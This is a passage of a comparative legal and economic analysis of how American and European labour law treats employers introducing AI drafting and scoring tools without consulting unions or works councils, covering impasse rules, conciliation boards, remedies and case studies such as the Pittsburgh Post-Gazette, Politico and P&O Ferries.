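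In France the insurer can refuse the council's condition, wait a month for its opinion and then start. The delay costs about 40,000 euros in lost savings, so the insurer has little financial reason to accept. In Germany it would have to go to a conciliation board. If the board took six months, the insurer would lose 240,000 euros in savings. An even chance that the board would then impose the condition for the remaining 30 months adds an expected 150,000 euros. The expected total of 390,000 euros is more than the condition itself would cost, so the insurer does better to accept.

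The same calculation supports the employers' main complaint. Even if the board were certain to reject the condition, the delay would still cost the insurer 240,000 euros. The council could therefore extract any concession that would cost less than that, however unreasonable.

### The American final offer

An American employer may act alone once talks with the union reach a genuine deadlock, or impasse. The leading case on employers acting before that point is *NLRB v. Katz* (1962), about a steel fabricator whose technical staff had recently chosen a union. During the negotiations the company changed its sick leave plan, introduced automatic wage increases and gave merit raises to 20 of about 50 employees. The Supreme Court held that an employer breaks the law by changing a condition under negotiation on its own, even if it is bargaining in good faith overall. The Court reasoned that such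 a change avoids the duty to negotiate much as a flat refusal would.

The merit raises are the closest parallel to AI scoring. The company had long reviewed pay every few months and could argue that it was only continuing its usual practice. Brennan replied that the raises depended heavily on managers' discretion, so the union could not tell whether the practice had changed and could insist on negotiating the criteria. The same reasoning would apply to an insurer that says it has always judged its staff's letters and now just uses software to do it.

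After a real impasse, the employer may impose terms it has already offered the union, but not larger pay rises. In *McClatchy Newspapers* (1996) the Board also held that a publisher could not use an impasse to impose a merit pay plan that gave it full discretion over the size and timing of rises. The American insurer would probably need the union's agreement to link pay to scores whose criteria it could change whenever it liked, however long the talks had lasted.

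During talks on a new contract, an employer generally cannot impose a change after simply announcing it and hearing the union's reply. It must wait for deadlock on the contract as a whole. The Board applied this rule to Visiting Nurse Services, a home-care agency in western Massachusetts, which in 1996 offered a 2 per cent rise together with a switch from weekly to fortnightly pay. The union refused because employees disliked the new pay schedule, and the agency introduced both anyway. The Board ruled against the agency, and the federal appeals court in Boston agreed.

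*Visiting Nurses Services v. NLRB*, a 1999 Supreme Court brief from the National Labor Relations Board, quotes the Board's reasoning from an earlier case. An employer that could settle subjects one at a time would eventually get every change it wanted, and the talks would be "little more than a ritual". Most consultation duties can fairly be described as notice and a chance to reply. There is an exception for unions that stall, at least in the federal appeals court covering Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

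It is hard to say when talks have reached an impasse. The National Labor Relations Act does not mention the term, as SHRM, an association of personnel managers, points out. Under the test from *Taft Broadcasting* (1967), the National Labor Relations Board considers the bargaining history, the good faith of both sides, the length of the talks, the importance of the disputed issues, and what each side understood about the state of the talks at the time.

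People who apply this test to the same facts can disagree. The Southwest Florida Symphony Orchestra held 14 bargaining sessions with its musicians' union in about a year. In October 2020 the musicians voted down what the orchestra called its last, best and final offer, and the orchestra declared an impasse a week after hearing the result. The administrative law judge agreed with the orchestra because the union had suggested no further concessions. The National Labor Relations Board reversed him because the union had said it would survey its members about the vote, and a similar survey that summer had led both sides to move. The Eleventh Circuit upheld the Board in *Southwest Florida Symphony Orchestra and Chorus Association v. NLRB* (2026), more than five years after the orchestra had acted. By then the orchestra had announced that it would close.

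A union cannot prevent an impasse simply by denying that one exists. Littler, a law firm that represents employers, describes a pension dispute in which an administrative law judge relied on the union's denial and the D.C. Circuit disagreed. Employers win some of these cases. After the mining company ASARCO made its final offer in September 2019, its unions went on strike and the company imposed its terms. An administrative law judge found that ASARCO had bargained in good faith and reached a lawful impasse, according to Buchalter (2026). Uncertainty about whether a judge will find an impasse at least gives a cautious employer a reason to hold one more meeting, which a fixed deadline would not.

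### The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette

The publisher of the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* was less cautious. Its contract with the Newspaper Guild expired in March 2017. According to the NLRB, the publisher wanted from the outset the right to outsource the Guild's work, set working hours on its own, and change or end the health plan at its discretion. It sent a final offer on 12 June 2020. On 20 July the Guild offered to go through its own September 2019 proposal, which the two sides had never finished discussing, and asked for dates. The publisher did not reply, and a week later it declared an impasse and imposed its terms.

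The federal appeals court in Philadelphia upheld the Board's ruling against the publisher in November 2025. Judge Cindy Chung (2025), in *PG Publishing Co., Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board*, gave special weight to the publisher's bad faith, because an employer that causes a deadlock by bargaining in bad faith cannot rely on that deadlock. The long talks and the importance of the disputed issues counted in the publisher's favour, but not enough to change the outcome.

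The Board had added that it would have found no impasse even without the bad faith, partly because some of the imposed terms were better for staff than the final offer, so the publisher still had room to move. An employer that imposes softer terms than it offered can therefore damage its own case. If the insurer decides in June that scores need not affect discipline, it should offer that to the union before imposing anything.

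Guild members struck from October 2022 to November 2025. In March 2025 the appeals court ordered temporary relief, and when the publisher did not comply, the National Labor Relations Board asked the court to hold it in contempt. On 7 January 2026 the owner, Block Communications, announced that the paper would close. The Inquirer (2026) reported that the company cited losses of more than 350 million dollars over 20 years, while the union blamed the company's long attempt to get rid of unions. The company then sold only the paper's assets to a nonprofit publisher, the Venetoulis Institute. According to Axios' *Post-Gazette cuts begin as nonprofit prepares to take over* (2026), the Guild's president said that about 80 per cent of the former strikers would lose their jobs.

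On 5 October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the publisher's appeal (Guild members in The Pittsburgh Progress, *Supreme Court declines to hear Post-Gazette's appeal of healthcare costs*, 2026). This ended the publisher's attempt to stop the Board from inferring bad faith from proposals alone. The refusal sets no precedent, so another employer can make the same argument. The company must now repay pay cuts and extra health costs, which *Billionaire newspaper owners hit dead end at Supreme Court* (Gruenberg, 2026) puts at about 5 million dollars. The Guild has since filed a charge against the new owner (Editor and Publisher, *Pittsburgh Newspaper Guild files labor charge against new Post-Gazette owners*). The Guild won at every stage of the case, but the publisher had imposed its terms more than six years before the last ruling, and most of the strikers no longer work there.

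### France

A French employer may go ahead once the council has given its opinion, even a negative one, without having to judge whether the talks are really deadlocked. If the council misses its deadline, the law treats its silence as a negative opinion. A judge can suspend a tool because the consultation did not take place, but not because the council had the better argument.

This is quick and predictable, but a reluctant manager knows exactly how long to hold out. According to the union, Infopro's managers conceded little beyond a training plan. A council that doesn't get its way in consultation must find another legal ground for a challenge, such as the risk to employees' health that persuaded a judge to stop the redundancies at Gisi.

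### The Netherlands

Dutch law requires an insurer that rejects the works council's advice on the drafting to give its reasons in writing and wait a month before carrying out its decision. During that month, the council can appeal to the Enterprise Chamber, a specialised division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal. Under article 26 of the Works Councils Act, the council wins if the employer, weighing the interests involved, could not reasonably have reached its decision. The court can then order the employer to withdraw the decision and undo its effects.

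The insurer would be in trouble if it had held back relevant documents, or had neither checked nor replied when the council warned that the drafts would contain errors about flood cover. If it had tested 200 drafts and published the error rate, it would be fairly safe even if the council still disagreed, because the judges do not ask whether they would have bought the tool themselves. An employer that does the work of a real consultation also does most of what it needs to defend itself later.

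Article 27 requires the council's consent for the scoring. If the council refuses, a local judge can give permission instead, but only if the refusal was unreasonable or weighty organisational, economic or social reasons require the decision. If the insurer goes ahead without consent or permission, the council can void the decision by objecting in writing within a month.

Who has to go to court matters a good deal. A council that dislikes the drafting tool must find a lawyer and sue within a month, or the insurer goes ahead. With the scoring, the insurer has to sue, and nothing changes until it wins.

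### Germany

The German right over monitoring is broader than its wording suggests. Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act covers technical devices "designed" to monitor employees' behaviour or performance, but the Federal Labour Court has long held that a device need only be capable of it, whatever the employer intends. In July 2024 the court applied the rule to a retailer's headsets, which let managers listen to conversations between shop staff, even though the conversations were not recorded.

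The lawyer Löffler explains in *Rechtlich relevante Aspekte beim Einsatz von KI (Teil VIII)* (2026) that most AI systems qualify on this reading, because they process a lot of employee data from which an employer could draw conclusions about people's work. *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025), a position paper by the textile employers' association Südwesttextil, accepts that the right extends to any AI that could monitor staff. CMS's *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI* gives the example of Microsoft's Copilot, which records who said what when it writes the minutes of a meeting. The insurer's drafting function could also fall under the rule if the tool logs which employee produced which letter and how long it took.

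If the insurer and its council cannot agree, either can call in the conciliation board. Each side names the same number of members, and they choose a neutral chair together. If they cannot agree on one, the labour court appoints the chair. The members first vote without the chair. If that vote is tied, they discuss it again and the chair votes too. The board's ruling replaces the agreement and binds both sides, though either has two weeks to ask the labour court to find that the board exceeded its discretion. The insurer pays all the board's costs.

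The council cannot block the tool forever by refusing to talk, because the insurer can take the matter to the board. This right is therefore weaker than a veto, though people often call it one. A board would probably allow the scoring with restrictions, such as showing managers only team averages, deleting individual scores after three months, or banning discipline based on a score alone.

The delay can be long if the losing side goes to court. A board in Hamburg issued a ruling on 6 April 2023. The local labour court rejected the works council's challenge that September, but in April 2025 the appeal court forbade the employer to carry out the ruling. The Federal Labour Court later lifted that ban (Bundesarbeitsgericht, *1 ABR 23/25*). The published order does not give the subject of the dispute, but a tool bought in 2023 could easily be obsolete by the end of such a case.

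### The Hamburg ChatGPT ruling

The Hamburg Labour Court limited the right on 16 January 2024, in one of the first German decisions on AI at work. A manufacturer of medical technology let employees use ChatGPT for work through private accounts, at their own expense, and published guidelines on the intranet. The works council wanted an urgent order banning ChatGPT and removing the guidelines (Fingerle and Schubert, 2024).

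The court refused, finding no right of co-determination under the rules on employees' conduct, technical monitoring or health protection, according to LexBlog. Bird & Bird explain that the court saw no risk of surveillance by the employer because staff used the tool voluntarily and only through a browser. The company had no access to the accounts.

The ruling covers little more than those facts. According to Loschelder's *Keine Mitbestimmung bei Guidelines für den Einsatz von ChatGPT* (2024), it applies only to employers that provide no AI infrastructure of their own. An insurer that bought a company licence, with an administrator who could see each employee's use, would be in a different position. The court also found no scoring of staff in the case before it. The decision came from a court of first instance in urgent proceedings.

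Under the ruling, however, an employer that pays for a secure company account needs the council's agreement, while one that tells staff to use their own accounts may not need it. The second arrangement is worse for customers, whose claims data would end up in private accounts, and for employees, who pay for their own tools. The Paris Court of Appeal's approach has less of this problem because the court held that private use did not excuse a company from consulting on its own tools.

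German employers have asked for changes to co-determination. *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung*, a guide that the industry association Bitkom published in February 2026, suggests the more modest solution of a works agreement that settles the main rules on AI in advance. HUMAINE's *Kommentierte Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung KI* (2026), a model agreement from a research centre in Bochum, notes that AI is spreading quickly but only a fraction of workplaces have agreed rules on it. In December 2026 Germany's national confederations of unions and employers agreed on a joint paper about the opportunities of AI, but not on the role of co-determination, according to *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026).

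The table applies each country's deadlock rule to the insurer.

| Country and function | The insurer must wait for | Who decides after that | What a court or board can review |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, scoring | Agreement or a genuine impasse | Insurer, within its last offer | Whether the impasse was real |
| France, drafting and scoring | The council's opinion or the end of its deadline | Insurer | Whether it consulted properly |
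| Netherlands, drafting | Advice, plus a month if it rejects the advice | Insurer | Whether the decision was reasonable |
| Netherlands, scoring | Consent or a judge's permission | Council or judge | Whether the refusal was unreasonable, or business reasons outweigh it |
| Germany, scoring | Agreement or a board ruling | Both sides together, or the board | The terms of use themselves |

### First contracts in the United States and Canada

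An American employer that never wanted a union benefits from every month that a new union goes without a contract, provided the employer does nothing that the National Labor Relations Board would call bad faith. The new union has no old contract to fall back on, and its members have won nothing yet. A year after the Board certifies the union, employees can ask for a vote to remove it, and by then some of the people who voted for it will have left.

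Bloomberg Law calculated in 2022 that new unions took an average of 465 days to sign a first contract. This average includes only unions that got a contract, so it understates the typical wait. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labour movement, reported in 2023 that 63 per cent of new unions had no contract a year after winning their election, and 43 per cent still had none after two years.

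*The Eyes of the Needles* (Ferguson, 2008) followed 22,382 attempts to unionise between 1999 and 2004 from the first petition. Only one in seven led to a contract within a year of certification, though many failed at or before the vote. Attempts that involved a charge of unfair labour practices were about 30 per cent less likely to produce a contract in that time. The deadlock rule is only one possible reason for these results, since some unions were weak and some employers could not afford what the union wanted.

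Canada is a better comparison because provinces adopted different rules at different times. In 1973, British Columbia became the first to let an outside body impose a first contract when the two sides could not agree on one, and several other provinces and the federal government followed. Some allow this only if one side has bargained badly, while others are less strict. In *First Contract Arbitration*, Susan Johnson (2010) compared jurisdictions with and without such laws over time and found that the laws cut strikes and lockouts over first contracts by about half. Arbitrators rarely had to impose a contract.

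Johnson's result fits the idea that a deadlock rule works mainly by changing the talks that come before it. An employer that expects an arbitrator to write the contract has less to gain from stalling. But she measured stoppages, not how good the contracts were or how seriously anyone listened, and provinces that pass such laws may differ in other ways. In the United States, a Senate bill introduced in 2025 would send unresolved first contracts to mediation after 90 days of talks and to binding arbitration 30 days later.

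### Whether a veto blocks useful technology

Critics of German co-determination argue that councils delay or weaken tools that would make firms more productive, and that firms expecting a fight do not propose such tools at all. Economists call this kind of problem hold-up. The opening calculation shows why the argument is plausible, but the measured effects are small and mixed.

*Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?* (Genz, Bellmann and Matthes, 2019) comes closest to a direct test. It combines a 2016 survey of German workplaces with official employment records. Workplaces with a council had significantly less digital technology than comparable ones without, but where many employees did physically demanding jobs, councils seemed to encourage it. The obvious interpretation is that councils support machines that reduce physical strain and are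 warier of other kinds. The insurer's claims staff work at desks, so on these findings its council would be more likely to slow adoption than encourage it.

*Robots and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2020) found the opposite association across Europe. Among more than 20,000 workplaces in 28 countries, those with employee representatives were more likely to use robots and data-analysis software, after the researchers allowed for other differences. Most of these representatives have weaker rights than a German works council, so the two studies can both be right. Belloc and colleagues say that their results do not establish cause and effect.

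Studies of employees' seats on company boards have stronger designs. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) uses a German reform of August 1994. Until then, workers held a third of the supervisory board seats in nearly all stock corporations. The reform ended this requirement for smaller corporations founded after that date but kept it for older ones. The older firms held more capital, which suggests that workers' seats did not discourage investment, and their wages were no higher.

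Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2021), in *Voice at Work*, found something similar in Finland, which in 1991 gave employees a right to representation on the boards of firms with at least 150 staff. They compared firms above and below the threshold, before and after the change. Affected firms' survival, productivity and capital intensity rose slightly, and job quality improved a little at most. A 2008 law on shop-floor representation had similarly limited effects. In interviews and surveys, people described the arrangement as a way to share information rather than a shift of power to workers.

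In *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022), Jäger, Noy and Schoefer reviewed this literature and added comparisons of countries before and after reforms from the 1960s to the 2010s. They found zero or slightly positive effects on firms and workers, and none on the economy as a whole. One of their explanations is that the laws give workers little authority, which limits how far the findings apply to AI. Worker representatives in a minority on a board can always be outvoted, but a works council can stop a scoring tool until a conciliation board has ruled, and the findings don't show that this stronger right is harmless.

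The other difficulty is that workplaces with works councils differ from those without. Fewer than one in ten eligible German workplaces has a council, and large ones are much more likely to have one. Large firms also buy more technology, so a study that did not adjust for size would make councils look helpful. Employees may also elect a council because they fear a reorganisation, which would make councils look like the cause of problems that were already coming. Genz and colleagues could adjust for size, industry and the make-up of the workforce, but not for how worried employees were.

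Surveys on AI itself have the same weakness. In 2022, the OECD surveyed 5,334 workers and 2,053 firms in manufacturing and finance across seven countries. Workers whose employers had consulted them about new technology were more likely to report that AI had improved their performance and working conditions. Consultation may have improved the tools, or considerate employers may both consult their staff and choose better tools. The survey also took place before most offices had a chatbot.

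The studies of adoption all measure how much technology a firm uses, not whether the technology was worth having. If the insurer's council proves that the tool misjudges letters about flood claims, and the insurer drops the scoring, the firm appears in the data as one that adopted less technology because it had a works council.

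## What a breach costs

The insurer could also switch the tool on without consulting anyone and wait to see whether somebody objects. Whether this is worth the risk depends on what a court, an arbitrator or an agency can do afterwards. These bodies have four main remedies, and most legal systems combine them.

- An order to start again makes the employer hold the consultation or the talks that it skipped.
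- An order to pause or undo the deployment makes it switch the tool off, and sometimes restore the jobs or conditions that the tool replaced.
- Compensation goes to the employees or the union for what the breach cost them.
- A fine goes to the state, whether or not anybody lost anything.

### An order to consult that comes too late

An order to start again works well if little has changed in the meantime. But suppose the insurer started scoring in September without telling anyone, and receives the court's order fourteen months later. By then twelve claims handlers have left, and the insurer has not replaced them because the tool drafts the letters they used to write. The old templates are out of date, and the vendor's contract has another year and a half to run.

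The insurer can still agree if the works council asks for team averages in place of individual scores. But if the council asks it to drop the tool, managers will correctly answer that they would have to hire and train twelve people. They could not have made that argument before the launch, when the original twelve were still in their jobs. The breach has given the employer its best reason for rejecting the council's opinion, and consultation on whether to use the tool has become an empty ritual.

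The Infopro councils also won a suspension, but according to the union, the company switched the tools back on after hearing the councils' views. Consulting the councils on time might have led to the same result.

American law can go further when an employer acts without bargaining over a step that required it. In *Fibreboard*, the Board ordered the manufacturer to bring the maintenance work back into the plant and rehire the dismissed workers with back pay. The Supreme Court approved this in December 1964, more than five years after the dismissals. After a unilateral change, the Board normally orders the employer to restore the old conditions if the union asks, repay what employees lost, and bargain. An American insurer that imposed scoring without bargaining might have to switch it off and cancel any discipline based on it, but it would owe no money if nobody had lost pay because of the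 scores.

### No imposed terms and no pay for lost bargaining

Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *H. K. Porter Co. v. NLRB* (1970), the Board cannot impose the terms that honest talks might have produced. The steelworkers' union won recognition at a plant in Danville, Virginia, in October 1961 and asked the company to deduct union dues from wages. The company already made deductions for insurance and charities, and it deducted union dues at some other plants. It refused in Danville because it was "not going to aid and comfort the union".

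The Board found that the company had refused the clause only to prevent a contract, and eventually ordered the company to grant it. The Supreme Court reversed the order. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the government supervises the procedure of bargaining and leaves the result to the two sides' strength. He conceded that the Board's powers might be too weak, but thought only Congress could extend them. He also blamed the delay of more than eight years mainly on the company's negotiators, who skillfully used every opportunity to stall. Justice William Douglas, dissenting with Justice Potter Stewart, would have let the Board impose a clause in the rare cases where an employer's only reason for refusing it was to avoid any agreement.

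If the American insurer stalled for three years over whether scores could lead to discipline, the Board could order it to keep talking but could not order it to drop the idea.

Later in 1970, in *Ex-Cell-O Corporation*, the NLRB also ruled out making employers compensate employees for the bargaining they had missed. The car workers' union had won an election in October 1964 at the company's plant in Elwood, Indiana. The company objected that the union had misled voters, and the Board took a year to reject the objection. The next day the company announced that it would refuse to bargain so that a court could review the vote. A trial examiner, who heard the case before the Board did, ordered the company to compensate the employees.

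The Board's majority agreed with him that its usual order was inadequate, since an order to bargain after two or more years does not restore the support a union has lost while waiting. But over two dissents, it overturned the compensation because it thought a large award came close to punishing a company for going to court over a debatable question. It also saw no way to work out what the two sides would have agreed, and thought that making an employer pay for a contract it never signed was much the same as imposing one.

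While the case was pending, several unions argued that employers had much to gain from breaking the law because they risked only "a mild reprimand" (*Labor Law–Remedies–An Assessment of the Proposed “Make-Whole” Remedy in Refusal-To-Bargain Cases*, Michigan Law Review).

### Longmont United Hospital

Fifty-two years later, the NLRB reconsidered whether an employer that refuses to bargain should pay its workers for the lost time, and it kept its old answer. In *Longmont United Hospital* (2026), nurses had finished voting by post on 7 July 2021. Because of disputes over ballots and the hospital's objections, the Board's regional director did not certify their union until 5 April 2022. The union asked for talks on 2 May, and the hospital refused in order to contest the certification. On 30 September 2022 the Board ordered it to bargain but left open whether it should also pay the nurses. The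 D.C. Circuit enforced the order on 13 June 2023, nearly two years after the vote. On 26 February 2026 the Board decided, by two votes to one, that the hospital should not have to pay.

The majority, James Murphy and Scott Mayer, argued mainly that the threat of damages would deter employers from seeking court review. No court can review a union's certification directly, and an employer that starts bargaining gives up its right to challenge the union in court, so it can get a ruling only by refusing to bargain. They reasoned that, if refusing risked damages, some employers would bargain with unions that had not really won. They also repeated the 1970 arguments about speculation and imposed terms, and added that the two sides would have to litigate over past pay rises while negotiating future ones, which would lead employers to offer less and unions to demand more.

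David Prouty, dissenting, thought there was "nothing technical about the harm" in a so-called technical refusal. He wanted the Board to set a bargaining schedule, give the union access to the workplace, and make the employer repay what the union spent on rebuilding its support. He also wanted employees compensated for any loss the General Counsel could prove, for instance by pointing to rises the employer had given its non-union staff over the same period. The employer would owe nothing if it won in court.

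Prouty has a good reply to the objection that the losses are speculative. Courts estimate uncertain losses all the time, and he would have made the government prove them. The majority's point about access to the courts is harder to answer, but it applies only to an employer testing a certification. An employer that skips a consultation over AI cannot rely on that point, because it could have consulted and still argued in court that it had no duty to.

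Bloomberg Law's *Labor Board Declines Strengthening Refusal-to-Bargain Remedies* (2026) called the ruling the official end of a campaign by Jennifer Abruzzo, the General Counsel under President Biden, to strengthen the remedies for refusing to bargain. In *NLRB Declines to Overrule Ex‑Cell‑O*, a note for clients of the law firm Littler, Zhang and Grow expect that more companies may challenge union certifications, especially after close votes or where staff turnover is high.

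An employer that changes working conditions while challenging a union in court may have to reverse the changes if it loses. If the insurer's staff elected a union because they feared the AI scoring, the insurer could put off talks for two years at little cost. But if it launched the scoring during those two years, it might have to remove it.

### Exceptions

The Board does award money in a few situations. When an employer closes an operation without bargaining over the effects, the union loses its bargaining power because its members no longer work there. In *Transmarine* (1968) the Board responded with limited back pay, which starts five days after its decision and runs until the two sides agree or reach a real impasse. Each employee receives at least two weeks' wages. If the insurer dismissed 40 claims staff earning 1,000 dollars a week without effects bargaining, it would owe them at least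 80,000 dollars, a small sum compared with their yearly wages of about two million dollars.

A union can also recover the cost of pointless negotiations. In the NLRB's *Frontier Hotel & Casino* (1995), a hotel's lawyer proposed cutting labourers' pay from $11.92 to $6.50 an hour and abolishing the pension plan. He told the unions that the general manager would be happy to see them strike. The hotel imposed its terms after three meetings with one union and four with the other. The Board ordered the hotel to pay both unions' negotiating expenses, but limited this remedy to unusually serious misconduct that had spoiled the core of the bargaining. The insurer that conceded a point on flood claims would fall well short of that standard.

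An interim injunction can do more about delay. Section 10(j) of the National Labor Relations Act lets the Board ask a federal court for temporary relief while a case is pending, and in 1970 the Board's majority recommended using this power fully. The Supreme Court has since made it harder to use. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Board had won an order making Starbucks take back seven workers dismissed from a Memphis café during a union campaign. Several appeals courts, including the one in that case, had granted such orders if the Board had reasonable cause to believe that the employer had broken the law. The Supreme Court held that the Board, like any other party, must show that it will probably win and that irreparable harm is likely without the order, and that the judge must weigh the hardship on each side and the public interest.

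A union opposing an AI tool would argue that the harm is irreparable because the department reorganises around the software within months. The insurer would reply that it can cancel the subscription at any time. That reply becomes less convincing as claims handlers leave, so the union would need to act early.

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) might not be able to act on a breach quickly. After a long period in 2025 when it could not decide cases, it regained that ability only on 7 January 2026, according to *Sixth Circuit Rules against NLRB's Cemex Decision*, a March 2026 bulletin from the law firm Faegre Drinker. Crystal Carey, who became General Counsel the same day, made the backlog her priority. A union must now send its first evidence within two weeks of filing a charge, and the case then waits until an investigator has time for it.

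The bulletin also describes a ruling of 6 March 2026 in which the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee struck down *Cemex*. That 2023 Board rule had made it easier for the Board to order an employer to bargain without a fresh election. The court objected that the Board had made a general rule while deciding one case, which is how it has made almost all its rules. Employers in those states may well try the same argument against other remedies.

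### The Politico arbitration

A union can avoid most of these limits by writing a duty to consult into its contract, because an arbitrator then enforces terms the employer has already accepted. Journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News did this in their first contract, which took effect on 1 February 2024.

The AI article in the contract that the Washington-Baltimore News Guild (2024) signed for Politico's journalists is weaker than its reputation. It allows Politico to adopt new AI technology, but the company must give 60 days' notice of any that will materially affect journalists' duties, and bargain over the effects if the union asks. If the two sides have not agreed after 60 days, Politico may put its final proposal into effect without showing that they have reached an impasse. The union also promised not to strike during the contract. However, AI used in newsgathering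 must meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight, and anyone who loses a job to AI gets ten extra weeks of severance pay.

In August 2024 Politico published AI-written "Live Summaries" of the Democratic National Convention, and again for the vice-presidential debate that autumn. The union filed its first grievance in August. According to NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations* (2025), one summary contained the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's style guide forbids, and somebody removed the errors without publishing the usual correction.

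In March 2025, with that dispute unresolved, Politico launched a second tool, Report Builder, which it had developed with the firm Capitol AI to write policy reports for paying subscribers. Some subscribers received reports that described *Roe v. Wade*, the abortion ruling that the Supreme Court overturned in 2022, as still law. The tool also made up lobbying causes for groups that did not exist.

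The arbitrator heard both complaints on 11 July 2025. Politico argued that the journalists' contract did not cover the tools because the company's technology and business side had developed them, according to *AI in Court*, an article by Boston DSA, a socialist group that supported the union. If that argument had succeeded, any employer could have escaped such a clause by choosing which department bought the software.

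The arbitrator ruled for the union on 26 November 2025. According to the union, he found that the company had given no notice of either tool, had not bargained, and had let both publish without human editing (NewsGuild, *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections*, 2025). Management said it respected the decision and told staff that Politico did "not plan on being left behind" (Ponsford, *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*, 2025).

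The award left the two sides to negotiate a remedy, which took several more months. The union announced in NewsGuild's *VICTORY* that by May 2026 Politico had agreed to shut down Report Builder and never revive Live Summaries.

Breaching the notice rule alone would probably not have ended Politico's use of the tools, because the company could have sent the notice, talked for 60 days and started again. The human oversight rule was harder to get around, because a tool that published unedited reports would have kept breaking the contract whatever procedure the company followed. A union that can win only one sentence about AI should probably ask for a standard the tool must meet rather than for notice.

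The win still took 15 months from the first grievance to the award, and reaching the agreement took up to six more. Report Builder stayed on sale for about a year of that time. The contract expires on 31 January 2027, so the two sides will have to renegotiate the clause. Other newsrooms have similar clauses. The NewsGuild's president told Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) that 85 to 90 of the union's contracts explicitly mention AI.

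### German and European prices

German fines are low. Under section 121 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer that informs its works council about planned technology late, untruthfully or not at all can be fined up to 10,000 euros, which the insurer's tool saves in about a week.

German employers fear an injunction. If the insurer starts scoring without the council's agreement, the council can ask the labour court to forbid it. Since 1994 the Federal Labour Court has allowed this for any breach of the co-determination rights in section 87, including the right over monitoring, even if the breach is not gross. Each violation of the order can then cost the employer up to 10,000 euros. German courts also treat rules imposed without the council's agreement as having no effect against individual employees, so a claims handler could refuse to work under the scoring and keep her job.

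A breach over the drafting function would have much milder consequences, because the council has only a right to be consulted about it and would have difficulty getting an injunction on that ground.

The European Union has tried to increase the penalties for multinationals. A European Works Council represents employees on cross-border matters in groups with at least 1,000 staff in Europe, including at least 150 in each of two countries. National penalties for ignoring a council have been small, with a maximum of 15,000 euros in Germany. In 2023 the European Parliament called for fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover and a right to have decisions suspended.

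The revised directive of November 2025 requires member states to set penalties that are effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and to take the company's turnover into account when setting fines. National laws must follow by January 2028 and will apply a year later. A group that introduces the same AI tool in twelve countries at once may eventually risk a serious fine, but its size will depend on each country's parliament.

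### Britain and P&O Ferries

British law relies on compensation, and only for job losses. An employer that proposes at least 20 redundancies at one establishment within 90 days must first consult representatives for at least 30 days, or 45 days if it proposes 100 or more. If it doesn't, an employment tribunal can make a protective award to every affected employee. Until April 2026 the maximum was 90 days' pay. If the employer did not consult at all, tribunals start at the maximum and reduce it if there is a good reason. The award is meant to punish the employer, so it doesn't depend on what employees lost. This avoids the problem that defeated the American employees, because nobody has to guess how the talks would have ended.

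P&O Ferries showed that an employer may choose not to consult when it knows what the breach will cost. On 17 March 2022 it dismissed 786 seafarers without warning, many of them by recorded video message, and replaced them with cheaper agency crews. A week later its chief executive, Peter Hebblethwaite, told a parliamentary committee that the company had been obliged to consult the unions and had decided not to, since no union would have accepted the plan. The company offered up to 13 weeks' pay in place of consultation, almost exactly the 90 days' pay that a tribunal could have awarded. This protective award is the only remedy, so no tribunal could have stopped the dismissals. The whole settlement cost about 36.5 million pounds, and the Insolvency Service decided that summer not to bring criminal charges.

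The Employment Rights Act 2025 doubled the maximum award for failing to consult to 180 days' pay from 6 April 2026. For its 40 claims staff, on 30,000 pounds a year each, the insurer's maximum liability rises from about 296,000 to 592,000 pounds. Keeping them employed for the 30 days of consultation would cost about 99,000 pounds, so skipping it looks foolish. P&O had more to gain from skipping consultation, because it expected to cut its crew costs permanently and because unions with 45 days' notice could have organised a strike. Doubling the award makes that choice more expensive, but a company can still pay the award instead of consulting.

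None of this covers an AI tool that changes people's work without leading to dismissals. A separate British law lets employees ask for a standing arrangement to be informed and consulted. The maximum fine under that law is £75,000, and in 2007 the publisher Macmillan had to pay £55,000 for ignoring its obligations.

### When a breach pays

An employer that thinks only about money will break the rule when

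g × m > p × C

where g is the monthly gain from using the tool, m the number of months that a proper procedure would have delayed it, p the chance that a court finds a breach, and C what that finding costs.

The insurer's tool saves 40,000 euros a month, so skipping a two-month French consultation gains it 80,000 euros. In the CS Group case, the judge capped the penalty at 90,000 euros over both orders, or about 45 euros for each CS Group employee in France. If that is the most the insurer risks, the breach is profitable on average unless the chance of a finding is above 89 per cent. An insurer ten times larger, with proportionally larger savings, would gain 800,000 euros, so the breach would be profitable even if a finding were certain.

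In France, a company owes the daily penalty only if it disobeys the judge. The suspension order matters more. If the insurer obeys it, the tool is off for the two months of the consultation, so it loses the 80,000 euros after all. Going back to the old templates and then retraining everyone would cost perhaps another 30,000 euros, which brings the cost of a finding to about 110,000 euros. The table shows the same calculation for the larger insurer, with every amount except the penalty ten times higher.

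| | Insurer | Insurer ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from skipping the consultation | €80,000 | €800,000 |
| Cost of a finding, capped penalty only | €90,000 | €90,000 |
| Breach pays if the chance of a finding is below | 89% | Always pays |
| Cost of a finding, suspension obeyed | €110,000 | €1,100,000 |
| Breach pays if the chance of a finding is below | 73% | 73% |

The more an employer gains from an AI tool, the more it loses when a court suspends the tool, whereas a capped penalty does not rise with that gain. A judge who relies on a financial penalty therefore has to guess how much the tool is worth to the company, which is unnecessary when ordering a suspension.

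The order has to come quickly, while there is still something to suspend. If it comes after the insurer has replaced the tool, the insurer keeps the 80,000 euros and pays nothing. If it comes before the launch, the insurer gains no time.

The model leaves out several factors. French law also makes it an offence to obstruct a works council, with a fine of up to 37,500 euros for a company. Lawyers cost money, and a council that has had to sue will be harder to deal with next time. But a council may not find out about the tool or may lack the energy to sue, and either lowers p. Above all, the model counts consultation only as a delay. If the claims handlers would have spotted the problem with flood letters, the insurer loses money by not asking them, even if no court orders it to pay.

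### From complaint to order

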